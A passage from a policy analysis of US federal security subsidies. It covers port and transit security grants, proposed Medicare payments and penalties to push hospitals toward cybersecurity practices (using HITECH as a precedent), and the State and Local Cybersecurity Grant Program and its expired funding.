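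Another reason the managers gave was that owners who already met the legal requirements were reluctant to spend their own money on anything further. If that is right, grants for work beyond the legal minimum often paid for security that the owners would not have bought alone. But the evidence is second-hand, and an owner hoping for a grant has reason to appear reluctant.

A match does not guarantee that federal money adds to the recipient's spending instead of replacing it, although GAO has argued that it does. A company that would have bought $100,000 worth of cameras anyway will still accept a grant for half the price. Waiving the match brings in companies that value the cameras at less than $50,000, but it also doubles the grant to the first company.

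DHS can also waive the match for a particular applicant, but the process was once so slow that it discouraged requests. GAO counted 22 steps. FEMA had told applicants to expect a decision in about 30 days, but approvals took an average of 126 days, and the slowest took 268. Of 31 requests, DHS had approved 22 and denied one, and the rest were pending or withdrawn. The later steps added an average of 52 days and overturned no recommendations for approval.

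GAO reported that in 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security let FEMA's administrator approve cost-share waivers, which removed six of the steps in the approval process. The current, stricter rules require a recipient to show new and significant financial hardship after receiving the award, so an applicant that already knows it cannot afford its share cannot request a waiver.

### Who receives the money

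The 50 percent match now affects only a small part of the programme. According to GAO, local public bodies received 65 percent of awards over the seven years to 2024, state bodies received 23 percent, and private companies and nonprofits together received 12 percent. The match may have discouraged some companies, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the private share of the money had already fallen to 13 percent in the fourth round in 2004.

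The programme therefore mostly moves money from the federal government to states and cities. If a grant replaces spending that a city had planned, the city can spend the savings on other services or cut taxes. The public gets no extra port security in that case, but the money doesn't go to shareholders either.

From 2018 to 2024, FEMA awarded $690 million to projects in 82 port areas, and eight of those areas received 56 percent of it. New York and New Jersey received $128.7 million. About 50 other port areas received nothing. In 2024, FEMA funded 326 projects but lacked the money for another 297 that it and the Coast Guard considered qualified.

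FEMA could use those 297 projects to estimate how often its grants pay for work that would have happened without them, which the scoring leaves out. It could ask the unsuccessful applicants a few years later whether they had bought the equipment anyway. Comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off in the same port would be especially informative, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Some applicants might delay their projects and reapply, so the follow-up would need to last several years.

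Boats, cameras and cybersecurity received 59 percent of the money from 2021 to 2024. The largest amount, $88.2 million, went to boats used to patrol waterways and respond to emergencies. People in four locations told GAO that a boat owned by one agency also helped others that had none. This is a good case for a subsidy because the buyer receives only part of the benefit. A camera that watches a public waterway also benefits others, while one that guards a single building mainly protects its owner.

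Cybersecurity shows how weak the bonus for national priorities can be. It was the only national priority in 2020, and FEMA aimed to give it half the money, but it received 12 percent. The 20 percent bonus can lift a cybersecurity project above a slightly better fencing project in the same port, but it cannot make up for a port risk score that is five or fifty times lower. It also doesn't help if few ports apply for cybersecurity work. FEMA had not checked whether the bonus changed which projects won. From 2021 to 2024, the annual share of money going to projects that earned the bonus varied from 16 to 42 percent, but the trend is hard to interpret because FEMA changed the rules for earning it during those years.

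### Expected and measured reductions in risk

Between 2018 and 2024, 91 percent of FEMA's port security grant money went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce one of the port's main vulnerabilities moderately or significantly. Reviewers made these judgements from applications, before anyone had bought the equipment. The judgements also count towards a project's score, so most winners would be expected to do well on them. The figure shows that FEMA mostly chose relevant projects, but it does not measure how much safer the ports became.

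The evidence from finished projects is much thinner. GAO interviewed people from nine port security committees, and all nine groups said the grants had reduced risk. At four ports, they said the Coast Guard's risk model showed an improvement after certain projects. Someone at another port had recorded fewer attempted intrusions after a grant paid for a barrier. In one location, cameras and boats bought with grants helped authorities catch a person who had dropped pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels. However, many of the people interviewed had received grants or hoped to, and GAO did not choose them to represent all ports.

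For two decades, auditors have asked for better measurement of the grants' effects. The Inspector General wrote in 2006 that it was not clear that DHS knew how much risk the grants had removed. In 2011 GAO found that a FEMA task force had drafted 11 possible measures of effectiveness the year before but had baseline data for only two. FEMA's risk model did not capture the effect of security improvements either, so a port could spend millions of dollars on new defences without lowering the vulnerability score that helped to decide its next grant.

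GAO recommended that the model take completed projects into account. FEMA replied in 2014 that this was not achievable, because it lacked the resources to measure the change in vulnerability every year and the Coast Guard's model could not handle projects that protect a whole port. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. FEMA adopted some measures, but most track administration, such as how quickly it processes awards. Others track how much money goes to building new capabilities and how much to maintaining old ones.

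FEMA is introducing the Port Risk Assessment Methodology, a tool for estimating each port's risks. People at the port will help produce a first estimate and update it every year as facilities, defences and threats change. FEMA hopes to use the results to show what the grants achieve and to help ports choose projects. These estimates would be clearly better evidence than the expectations applicants state in their applications. But the people supplying the information may also be applying for grants, and a fall in risk after a grant does not show what the port would have done without the money.

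Ports also struggle to replace worn-out equipment. One port told GAO that its fireboat was nearly obsolete after about 15 years in salt water and that another grant was very unlikely to cover a replacement. Federal law limits the government's share of most equipment projects to $1 million. Only about 9 percent of the money awarded from 2021 to 2024 went to maintaining existing capabilities.

### Transit grants

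The Transit Security Grant Program protects bus, passenger rail and ferry systems, and its applicants skip most of the steps required of port applicants. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program* (2026) limits applications to public transit agencies on a published list. DHS chooses them by ridership and by whether they serve cities that have qualified for its urban security grants. The list also gives the amount each agency can request. If an agency does not apply, DHS divides its money among those that do.

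Transit agencies pay no match, and offering to contribute does not improve their chances. An agency must have a security plan based on an assessment from the previous three years and take part in a regional security group. It can spend the money on items such as cameras, stronger tunnels, bomb-detecting dogs and overtime for extra patrols. The port programme does require a match, but a ferry system can use the transit programme only if it is on that programme's eligibility list. A ferry operator that qualifies for both programmes must choose one each year.

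Fixed amounts make the money predictable and spare agencies the expense of competing for it. They also make it easy for a grant to replace planned spending. An agency that had already budgeted for cameras and patrols could pay for them with the grant and use its own money to run more buses.

The argument for paying the whole cost is that transit agencies are public bodies with tight budgets, they protect large numbers of people in places that are hard to close off, and no private owner profits from the improvements. The argument is much weaker for a wealthy company, even if an attack on it would harm just as many outsiders.

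Audits of the transit programme have found some of the same management problems as in the port programme. In 2009, GAO found that FEMA had no systematic way to track individual transit projects through its approval process. Two years later, GAO reported that FEMA used the same data system for port grants and had not changed it. Staff kept their own spreadsheets and sometimes lost information. In 2023, GAO called on FEMA to make its transit grant decisions more transparent, and in 2025 it made the same request about port grants.

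### Funding in late 2026

Both programmes are still funded, but neither is large. In fiscal year 2026, DHS offered $95 million for ports and expected to make about 200 awards, compared with the $90 million Congress provided in 2025. It offered $88.35 million for transit through about 25 awards. The largest planned transit award, $33.9 million, is 38 percent of that total.

FEMA released the port announcement on June 24 (Maritime Commons, *FY2026 Port Security Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Applications for both programmes closed a month later, and DHS planned to make the awards by the end of September. Recipients have until August 2029 to finish their projects.

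Some recent federal grants to ports pay for maintenance as well as new equipment. In October the Port of Galveston in Texas announced four FEMA grants totaling about $1.18 million, according to Cruise Industry News' *Port Galveston Strengthening Security with $1.18M Federal Grants* (2026). The port will combine the grants with its own funds to expand video surveillance, install smart padlocks and maintain its security systems, among other things.

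The port programme's 2026 budget is about a quarter of the $389 million it had in both 2008 and 2009, before adjusting for inflation. Boats and other equipment have become more expensive since then, and many of the items ports bought with the earlier grants now need replacing.

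## Hospital cybersecurity: payments first, penalties later

Ports face no penalty for not applying for security grants. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a stronger incentive for hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, would first pay hospitals to adopt certain cybersecurity practices, then a few years later cut its payments to those that had not. Medicare has this leverage because most American hospitals depend on it for a large part of their income. It had already used the same sequence to move hospitals from paper to electronic records.

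### The electronic records programme

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH) offered money to hospitals that installed approved electronic record systems and showed "meaningful use" of them, for example by collecting required data. The penalties began later, in fiscal year 2015. Medicare normally raises the rates it pays hospitals every year, and a hospital that did not show meaningful use lost a quarter of that increase in 2015, half in 2016 and three quarters from 2017. *Payment Adjustments & Hardship Exceptions for Eligible Hospitals and CAHs* (2014), a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives an example in which the one-quarter penalty reduces a 2 percent increase to 1.5 percent.

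According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* (2026), 98 percent of hospitals took part in the payment program, and together they received $21.8 billion. But some of them would have bought electronic records without the payments.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha estimated the effect of the payments by comparing eligible hospitals with those the law had left out. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes their data on 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. Before the payments began in 2011, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by 14.2 points a year, an increase of 11 points. Growth among the ineligible hospitals also rose, from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. If growth among eligible hospitals would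 have risen by the same 3.2 points without HITECH, the programme added the other 7.8 points a year.

Over five years, that comes to 39 of the 71 percentage points by which adoption rose. The payments therefore caused a little more than half of the new adoption, but Medicare and its sister programme Medicaid also paid hospitals that would have adopted without help. The average eligible hospital received about $4.9 million. Hospitals had received $21 billion altogether, and roughly 1,660 of them adopted because of the payments, which works out to about $12.6 million per additional adopter.

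Some of those 1,660 would probably have adopted later. AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017) reports that Adler-Milstein and Jha thought hospitals already planned to adopt electronic records in the long term, and that HITECH made them a priority. Adler-Milstein left open whether the money was well spent, but expected the spending to look better after another decade.

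The comparison group is the weakest part of the study. It consisted of psychiatric, long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals, which differ from general hospitals in many ways. Wolf, Harvell and Jha had found that few of them used electronic records, in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*. The eligible hospitals were already adopting faster before any money arrived, and they might have pulled further ahead without it, since new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Walker, Mora and colleagues (2016), in *Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives*, compared the same kinds of hospitals from 2009 to 2013 and found similar growth rates in both groups. That casts some doubt on the size of the effect, although a group that starts near zero can grow at the same rate while adding far fewer adopters.

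The study also can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, so the 7.8 points include both. Eligible hospitals knew from the start that Medicare would cut their rates from fiscal 2015, and ineligible hospitals faced neither the payment nor the cut.

For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein says this fits the view that hospitals had lacked a reason to invest. A government that excludes profitable owners because it assumes they would pay for security themselves may therefore exclude some of the owners whose behaviour it could change most.

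Installing a system was also easier to reward than using it well. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports complaints that HITECH became a "check the box" exercise and did little to spread advanced uses such as exchanging data between hospitals. Small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt even basic systems, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (2026). Both problems matter more for security, because attackers look for weaknesses that the checklist doesn't cover and for hospitals that have fallen behind.

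### From the 2025 budget to a Senate bill

In January 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary cybersecurity goals for health care, divided into essential and enhanced practices. They include basic steps such as installing software updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Two months later, President Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025 proposed to pay for these practices and then enforce them. HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration’s FY 2025 Budget* (2024) gives the schedule:

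- In fiscal 2027 and 2028, Medicare would pay $800 million to about 2,000 high-need hospitals to adopt the essential practices, an average of $400,000 each.
- From fiscal 2029, a hospital without the essential practices could lose up to the whole annual increase in its Medicare rates.
- In fiscal 2029 and 2030, Medicare would offer $500 million to all hospitals for the enhanced practices.
- From fiscal 2031, the penalty could also include up to 1 percent of the base payment, and hospitals would need the enhanced practices too.

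Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, would lose no more than 1 percent in total.

HITECH paid the average hospital about twelve times what a high-need hospital would have received in the first two years of this plan. But the plan's maximum penalty was harsher than HITECH's, which never took more than three quarters of the increase. The administration estimated the ten-year cost at $1.348 billion, slightly more than the $1.3 billion in payments, so the estimate shows no visible savings from penalties. Officials may have expected nearly every hospital to comply, or may have left the penalties out.

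The plan needed a law, and in September 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced S. 5218, the U.S. Senate's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). Section 201 kept the budget's two payments but phased in much smaller penalties. In fiscal 2029 a hospital without the essential practices would lose a quarter of a percentage point from its annual increase. The penalty would grow each year until 2033, when a hospital without the enhanced practices would lose one percentage point of the increase and 1 percent of its base payment.

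Section 201 would pay any eligible hospital that asked for its share. The hospital would not have to return the payment if it never adopted the essential practices. HITECH generally paid hospitals for showing that they used their new systems, whereas this bill would pay them to start adopting the practices. Hospitals also would not have to match the money or maintain their previous security spending, so, as with the port grants, the money could replace spending they had already planned. HHS would not start choosing the practices until fiscal 2027, the year the payments began, so some hospitals might receive money before they knew exactly what the rules required.

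Once the penalties began, each hospital would have to attest every year that it had adopted the practices. To check such claims, the bill would also require hospitals, insurers and their vendors to hire independent auditors every year, test whether they could recover from an attack, and publish a statement of compliance signed by the chief executive. Anyone who knowingly submitted false documents could face up to ten years in prison. HHS could exempt smaller organisations from the audits and tests if the burden significantly outweighed the benefit.

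### What one hospital would do

Suppose a high-need hospital receives $20 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care, and Medicare raises its rates by 3 percent each year, which adds $600,000. For simplicity, the table holds the $20 million constant and divides the second payment equally among about 4,270 hospitals, the number eligible under HITECH.

| Fiscal year | Payment for security | Budget's maximum penalty | S. 5218's penalty |
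|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 59 | 600 | 50 |
| 2030 | 59 | 600 | 150 |
| 2031 | 0 | 800 | 250 |
| 2032 | 0 | 800 | 350 |
| 2033 | 0 | 800 | 400 |

*Thousands of dollars, rounded. The penalties apply only if the hospital does not comply.*

Suppose the first $400,000 covers setting up the essential practices, and maintaining them costs $300,000 a year. *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Healthcare Cybersecurity* (Townsend, 2026) puts the average cost of a health care breach at $10 million. If the hospital would bear all of that cost, and the practices cut its yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, they are worth $100,000 a year to it. Their net cost is then $200,000 a year, so the hospital will adopt them only if the penalty for not doing so is larger than that.

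The hospital complies from the start under the budget's maximum penalty, but under S. 5218 it saves money by accepting the penalties of $50,000 in 2029 and $150,000 in 2030. The Medicare penalty doesn't exceed $200,000 until 2031, when the hospital would also need the enhanced practices, so it might wait even longer. Meanwhile it could keep the $400,000. Fines under the bill's other provisions might lead it to comply sooner.

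A different hospital might want to adopt the practices but be unable to raise the money to start. The first payment could then determine whether it adopts them, and the penalty could be irrelevant. The case for paying first therefore depends on how many hospitals lack money and how many lack a reason to act. Section 201 would pay both kinds, because its definition of high need includes every ordinary hospital in a rural area, whatever its finances.

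### The 2026 bill

S. 3315, the U.S. Senate's *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2026*, relies on a general legal requirement instead of Medicare penalties. A Senate committee approved it by 22 votes to 1. The committee's version would direct HHS to require private health care organisations and their vendors to adopt minimum practices, including encryption, multifactor authentication and regular penetration tests. These rules would take effect three years after the bill became law.

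The text would also let HHS award grants of up to three years to non-profit hospitals, rural clinics, community health centres and facilities serving Native Americans. Recipients could use the money to hire and train staff, replace old systems or pay outside specialists. Applicants would have to explain how they would measure progress and continue the work after the grant ended. The second requirement addresses a weakness of the port grants, which have left some recipients with equipment they cannot afford to replace. For-profit hospitals could not apply, although HITECH appears to have changed their behaviour the most.

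The two bills differ in how certain the money is. Under S. 5218, Medicare "shall" pay $1.3 billion from a trust fund. Under the committee text of S. 3315, HHS "may" award grants, and the text authorises "such sums as may be necessary", which provides nothing until Congress separately approves an amount. A hospital could be bound by the new standards without receiving any help. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) includes the minimum standards but no grants in its list of the main provisions of the version that the full Senate passed.

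The Senate passed S. 3315 by unanimous consent around the start of October 2026. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. S. 5218 expired that way with the previous Congress, and Warner and Wyden reintroduced their plan on September 17, 2026, again with mandatory standards, as Gatz (2026) reported in *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity*. The new version still offers hospitals $1.3 billion, according to Muoio (2026), in *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*. The budget proposal never became law. Its payments were supposed to begin in fiscal 2027, which started in October.

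HHS could also impose requirements without a new law, through the security rule it issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The rule governs how hospitals, insurers and their vendors protect electronic health information. At the end of 2024 HHS proposed a stricter version that would require encryption and a second proof of identity at login. S. 3315 would order HHS to add many of the same requirements to the rule, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not expect the department to adopt them all on its own. In October 2026 ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates health care security, still described the cybersecurity goals as voluntary in *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026).

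Some hospitals may receive help in kind before any new money. Geller (2026) reported in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* in late October that the federal government had started a pilot programme for small and rural providers.

### The hospitals' objections

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, supports the voluntary goals but opposed the budget's penalties. Its *AHA House Statement* (2024) argues that cutting Medicare payments would leave hospitals with less money for defence, and that the proposed help per hospital was "extremely limited". It also objects to treating hospitals as if they were at fault for crimes against them.

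A hospital that complies in time pays no penalty, so the first argument applies only to hospitals that cannot or will not comply. It is a serious objection for those that cannot. In the example above, the maximum penalty of $600,000 is twice what the hospital needs each year to run the essential practices, so paying it would leave the hospital even less able to meet the standard the following year.

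Wyden and Warner's bill deals with this through smaller penalties and a hardship exception. HHS could excuse a hospital for reasons such as bankruptcy, a natural disaster or poor internet access. The hospital would have to renew the exception every year and could normally have it for no more than five years. But smaller penalties also give hospitals that could afford the practices more reason to put them off. If HHS could tell which hospitals were in real difficulty, excusing them and setting a larger penalty for the rest would target the penalties better.

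The association has a stronger argument about the size of the payments. Four hundred thousand dollars might pay for new login software and some consultants, but it would not fund an experienced security team for long. The association also says hospitals have already invested billions of dollars in security. If so, some of the $1.3 billion would go to hospitals for practices they already had. That is a reason to direct the money to the hospitals furthest behind rather than simply increase the total.

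The association's other main objection is that most of the danger comes from outside hospitals. Vendors and other non-hospital organisations accounted for more than 95 percent of the 2023 health care breaches that exposed more than a million records. A later ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, exposed the information of 190 million people, and even a hospital with excellent security could have done little to prevent it.

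The 95 percent figure overstates the point. Few individual hospitals hold a million people's records, so a list of the largest breaches will mostly contain companies that store data for many hospitals. Counting records also misses much of the harm to patients. An attack that shuts down one hospital's computers can delay treatment without exposing any records, and its success may well depend on the hospital's own defences.

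The objection is still partly valid, because the budget plan penalised only hospitals. Both Senate bills would largely fix this by setting standards for vendors too. S. 5218 would impose stricter requirements on any organisation whose failure would badly disrupt health care across the country, probably including a company like Change Healthcare. Securing vendors could also make hospitals' own spending more worthwhile, as in the earlier example of a company whose supplier might let an intruder in. But vendors would probably pass some of their costs on to hospitals, and neither bill offers payments to for-profit vendors.

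### Would Congress enforce the penalty?

A hospital that starts preparing in 2027 for a penalty in 2029 has to guess whether the government will impose the penalty. Threatening it encourages hospitals to prepare, but imposing it after the deadline means taking money from hospitals with weak defences, many of them in poor or rural areas. Lawmakers may then prefer to postpone the penalty, and hospitals that expect this have less reason to prepare. By then, the government will already have made the payments.

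Even a moderate chance of a waiver can make a small penalty ineffective. The hospital in the example would comply only if its expected penalty exceeded $200,000 a year. Under the budget's maximum penalty of $600,000, it would comply unless it thought the chance of a waiver was above two thirds. Under S. 5218's maximum of $400,000, that threshold would fall to one half. If the chance of a waiver were one half, the bill's 2031 penalty of $250,000 would amount to an expected penalty of only $125,000.

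Hospitals' expectations can also reinforce each other, because each hospital's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as in the airline example. Medicare can penalise a few non-compliant hospitals without much protest, but if a thousand miss the deadline, every senator will hear from hospitals at home, and a delay becomes much more likely. S. 5218 would require HHS to publish the number of non-compliant hospitals in each state. That might embarrass hospitals into complying, but it would also show senators how many of their state's hospitals stood to lose money.

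HITECH is the best evidence on whether such penalties survive, and it is mostly encouraging. The penalties took effect on schedule. Medicare also penalised doctors and other clinicians, whom the law covered separately. It cut payments to 257,000 of them in 2015, 209,000 in 2016 and 171,000 in 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. The government was therefore willing to penalise many clinicians, although most of them lost little. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS: 209K Docs to be Hit with MU Penalties in 2016* reports that nearly 117,000 of the clinicians penalised in 2016 would lose less than $1,000 each, presumably far less than compliance would have cost them.

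After the penalties began, Congress passed a law in December 2015 that made hardship exceptions easier to obtain for both hospitals and clinicians (American College of Cardiology, *EHR Incentive Program Updates*, 2016). The following month, CMS introduced a simpler application and gave hospitals until April 1 to use it, according to the law firm Polsinelli. Healthcare Dive reported that about a third of the clinicians penalised in 2017 could have avoided the penalty by applying for an exception under the new law.

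The cybersecurity penalties would be harder to sustain than HITECH's. HITECH's generous payments brought almost every hospital into the programme, so few were left to demand relief when the penalties began. Cybersecurity payments averaging $400,000 would leave many more hospitals short of the standard, including some that had tried to meet it. Security standards also have to change as attackers change their methods. S. 5218 would have HHS review its minimum requirements at least every two years, and each revision would give hospitals a new reason to ask for more time.

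Medicare could rely less on the later penalty by paying part of the money up front, for set-up costs, and the rest only after an auditor confirmed that the practices were in place. A hospital that did nothing would not receive the second part, and Congress would not have to take anything away. Medicare could still lose the first part unless the law required hospitals that never adopted the practices to repay it.

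## Cybersecurity grants for states, towns and rural utilities

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 funds cybersecurity for states, towns and small electric utilities. It authorised $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and $250 million for the Energy Department's Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity program. Congress has yet to pass a law that pays hospitals for cybersecurity. The state and local programme has now run out of new money, so it shows what can happen to subsidised security when a subsidy ends.

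The Energy Department's programme covers rural electric cooperatives and utilities owned by towns and other local governments. Investor-owned utilities also qualify if they sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. In 2023 the department offered about $9 million in cash and technical help through a three-stage competition. Utilities could win prizes for committing to improve their security, then for planning the work, and finally for doing it.

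Small utilities and towns have a stronger case for help than large ones because much of the cost of security does not depend on size. A security analyst paid $150,000 a year costs a cooperative with 10,000 customers $15 per customer annually, but costs a utility with a million customers 15 cents.

### From Washington to a town's computers

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program divides its money by formula, so states do not compete for it. Under its statute in the U.S. Code, the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico each receive 1 percent of the year's money, four smaller territories receive 0.25 percent each, and tribal governments share 3 percent. The remaining 44 percent is divided half by total population and half by rural population.

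A state with 2 percent of the country's people and 4 percent of its rural people would receive 1 + 0.44 + 0.88 = 2.32 percent of the money, or about $9.3 million in a year when Congress provided $400 million. A state with 0.2 percent of the people and 0.5 percent of the rural people would receive about $4.6 million, roughly five times as much per resident as the first state.

The formula does not include risk, whereas the port programme multiplies every project's score by the port's risk. As with the transit grants, the money is predictable, but some of it may go where attacks are less likely or would do less harm. Congress asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to study a risk-based formula by September 2024. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that CISA missed the deadline and expected to finish in 2025.

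Each state has to write a cybersecurity plan with 16 required elements, such as how it will monitor its networks and help rural areas. A committee that includes local governments, public schools and health institutions must approve the plan, and at least half its members must have professional experience in cybersecurity or information technology. CISA then reviews the plan, and FEMA manages the grant money.

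A state that receives $1 million must make at least $800,000 available to local governments within 45 days. At least $250,000 of the grant must benefit rural areas, and the state can count this towards the $800,000. It can spend no more than $50,000 on administering the grant.

If local governments agree, the state can give them services instead of cash. For example, it might buy security software under one contract and offer it to hundreds of towns. This is often more useful because many towns have nobody to choose and run the software. Tennessee's chief information officer, Darby (2026), told a House hearing in May that many of the state's local governments have no dedicated technology staff.

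The statute forbids supplanting, but it lets a government use the grant for something it previously paid for itself. A city that bought login tokens last year can therefore buy more with a grant this year. To prove supplanting, an auditor would need to show that the city had cut its own spending because of the grant.

### A match that rises each year

The maximum federal share of a project's cost fell by ten percentage points with each year's grants:

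| Fiscal year | Authorised funding | Federal share, one state | Federal share, group of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 90% | 100% |
| 2023 | $400 million | 80% | 90% |
| 2024 | $300 million | 70% | 80% |
| 2025 | $100 million | 60% | 70% |

A state applying alone had to contribute 11 cents for each federal dollar in the first year and 67 cents in the fourth. The low early match helps reluctant governments start, and the later increases are presumably meant to get them used to paying the costs themselves. The lower match for groups encourages states to share projects, although none of the seven applicants whose files GAO examined had joined a group.

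Of the 56 eligible states and territories, 54 applied for grants in 2022 and 55 in 2023. But officials from six of the nine that GAO interviewed said they had difficulty meeting the matching requirement. One could not afford the first year's 10 percent and obtained waivers for both years. GAO did not choose the nine to represent the whole country.

One official told GAO that larger communities could absorb the cost share but smaller ones struggled to take part. As the required match rises, the programme may therefore increasingly fund towns that could have afforded the work anyway and exclude those where a grant would add the most security.

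DHS can waive the match for economic hardship, but by statute it must consider *changes* in unemployment and in eligibility for food assistance. A state that has been poor for decades may show no change in either. DHS can also consider other factors, so such a state might still get a waiver.

### What the grants bought

By August 2024, DHS had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, according to GAO. That was an average of about $205,000 per project, and less than a third of what DHS had offered in the first two years. It offered $185 million in the first year, according to Reynolds in *New funding announced for State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, and $374.9 million in the second, according to CISA's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

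The slow start was partly deliberate. DHS let states apply before they had chosen any projects and held the money until they chose them. All seven recipients GAO examined had nothing to report for 2023 because they had not yet submitted projects or spent the funds.

GAO counted 839 projects that DHS had approved. The largest group, 333 projects costing about $75 million, combined several kinds of work. Another 187 projects, costing about $22 million, were for upgrading equipment, and 43 monitoring projects cost about the same. States also planned to spend about $20 million on assessing risks and $15 million on training. These figures do not show how many projects were finished or whether they prevented any attacks.

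Darby said Tennessee had received about $21 million over the four rounds, protected 89,684 endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices on a network) and trained 21,236 local government employees. These figures show that the money reached local governments, but they don't measure how many breaches it prevented, since some of the devices might never have been attacked.

Tennessee also measured progress through the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a free annual self-assessment that grant recipients had to complete. Among 208 organisations that took part every year from 2023 to 2025, the average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale. The improvement is encouraging, but the organisations graded themselves, and those that took part every year were probably more committed than the rest. The questions also changed in 2025. The review has since been discontinued,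 so it is harder to tell whether the gains last.

New York has the most interesting evidence because it measured attacks. Colin Ahern, the state's security director, said at the same hearing as Darby that ransomware incidents reported to the state had fallen from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026. At the 2023 rate, New York would have expected four or five in those four months, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Weaker reporting is also unlikely to explain it, since the state now requires local governments to report incidents.

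But Ahern did not compare New York with similar states that had invested less, so the fall could reflect changes among ransomware gangs. Even if New York's defences did cause the fall, the federal programme would not account for all of it, because Ahern described the monitoring software on 102,806 local devices as a state investment. He linked the federal grants specifically to more than 112,000 physical login tokens for over 160 local governments, school districts and public authorities.

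Ahern also compared two intrusions in 2024. A county with the state's monitoring service contained and fixed one in 37 minutes, while a county without it took two days to deal with a similar attack. Two cases cannot establish the average benefit, but they show how monitoring might reduce damage from attacks it does not prevent.

Ahern said that New York's shared services had saved local governments more than $19 million over three years, but also that small governments would otherwise have had "no realistic path" to such tools. A town saves money only if it would have bought the tools itself, so the $19 million is better evidence that the services relieved local budgets than that they added protection.

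### When the money stopped

States knew from the start that the programme would end on September 30, 2025. Route Fifty's *As cyber grant program hits the halfway mark, feds laud states’ progress* (2024) quotes a speaker who thought renewal unlikely and advised states to argue for more money by showing what their projects had achieved.

The final round offered $91.75 million, according to HigherGov's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2025). Recipients can spend it until August 2029, so projects could continue after new grants stopped. The programme's legal authority then expired as scheduled, just before a 43-day government shutdown. The deal that ended the shutdown in November revived the programme but left its funding unsettled, according to Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program*.

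That extension lasted until January 30, 2026. Congress later extended the programme again, until September, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026). The extensions kept the programme's rules in force but gave states no new money, and MeriTalk reported in May that the programme was still unfunded.

The House's longer-term solution was the *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act* (PILLAR Act), which it passed by voice vote in November 2025. The bill would continue the programme through fiscal 2033 and extend it to the control systems that run equipment such as water pumps. The federal share would stay at 60 percent for a single state and 70 percent for a group.

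From fiscal 2028, the federal share would rise by another five percentage points for states that had introduced multi-factor authentication for their critical infrastructure by October 2027. For a state with a $4 million grant, this would reduce the required match from about $2.67 million to $2.15 million. The saving of roughly $500,000 a year might persuade a state that had nearly finished the work, but might not cover the cost for one that had barely started.

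The PILLAR Act would end the annual increases in the match, but it would require states to measure in their plans their progress towards taking over some or all of the costs. The act would not provide any money itself. Dowdall and Conover, in *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, note that Congress would have to decide the amount each year, whereas the 2021 law provided four years of funding in advance. A state's programme could therefore be authorised until 2033 without the state knowing whether it could renew its software the following year.

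Senators Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn introduced a more modest bill in December 2025. In April, NASCIO (2026), the association of state chief information officers, described it as a one-year extension with $300 million. The association supported the bill as a stopgap but wanted a long-term renewal. It also warned that the "extremely high" matching requirement could keep some governments from participating. Neither bill has passed the Senate. Dowdall wrote that the Hassan-Cornyn bill had not advanced since the Senate referred it to committee.

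In June, NASCIO (2026) and five other state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for fiscal 2027, more than three times the programme's final round. They called this consistent with the programme's average funding, although the original $1 billion over four years averages $250 million a year. Technology industry groups had earlier proposed $4.5 billion over two years, nine times that annual average.

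States were losing other federal help at the same time. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that the government had withdrawn funding from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit that gave free monitoring and advice to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators. States could not use their cybersecurity grants to buy membership, according to Ahern, who wanted Congress to lift the restriction.

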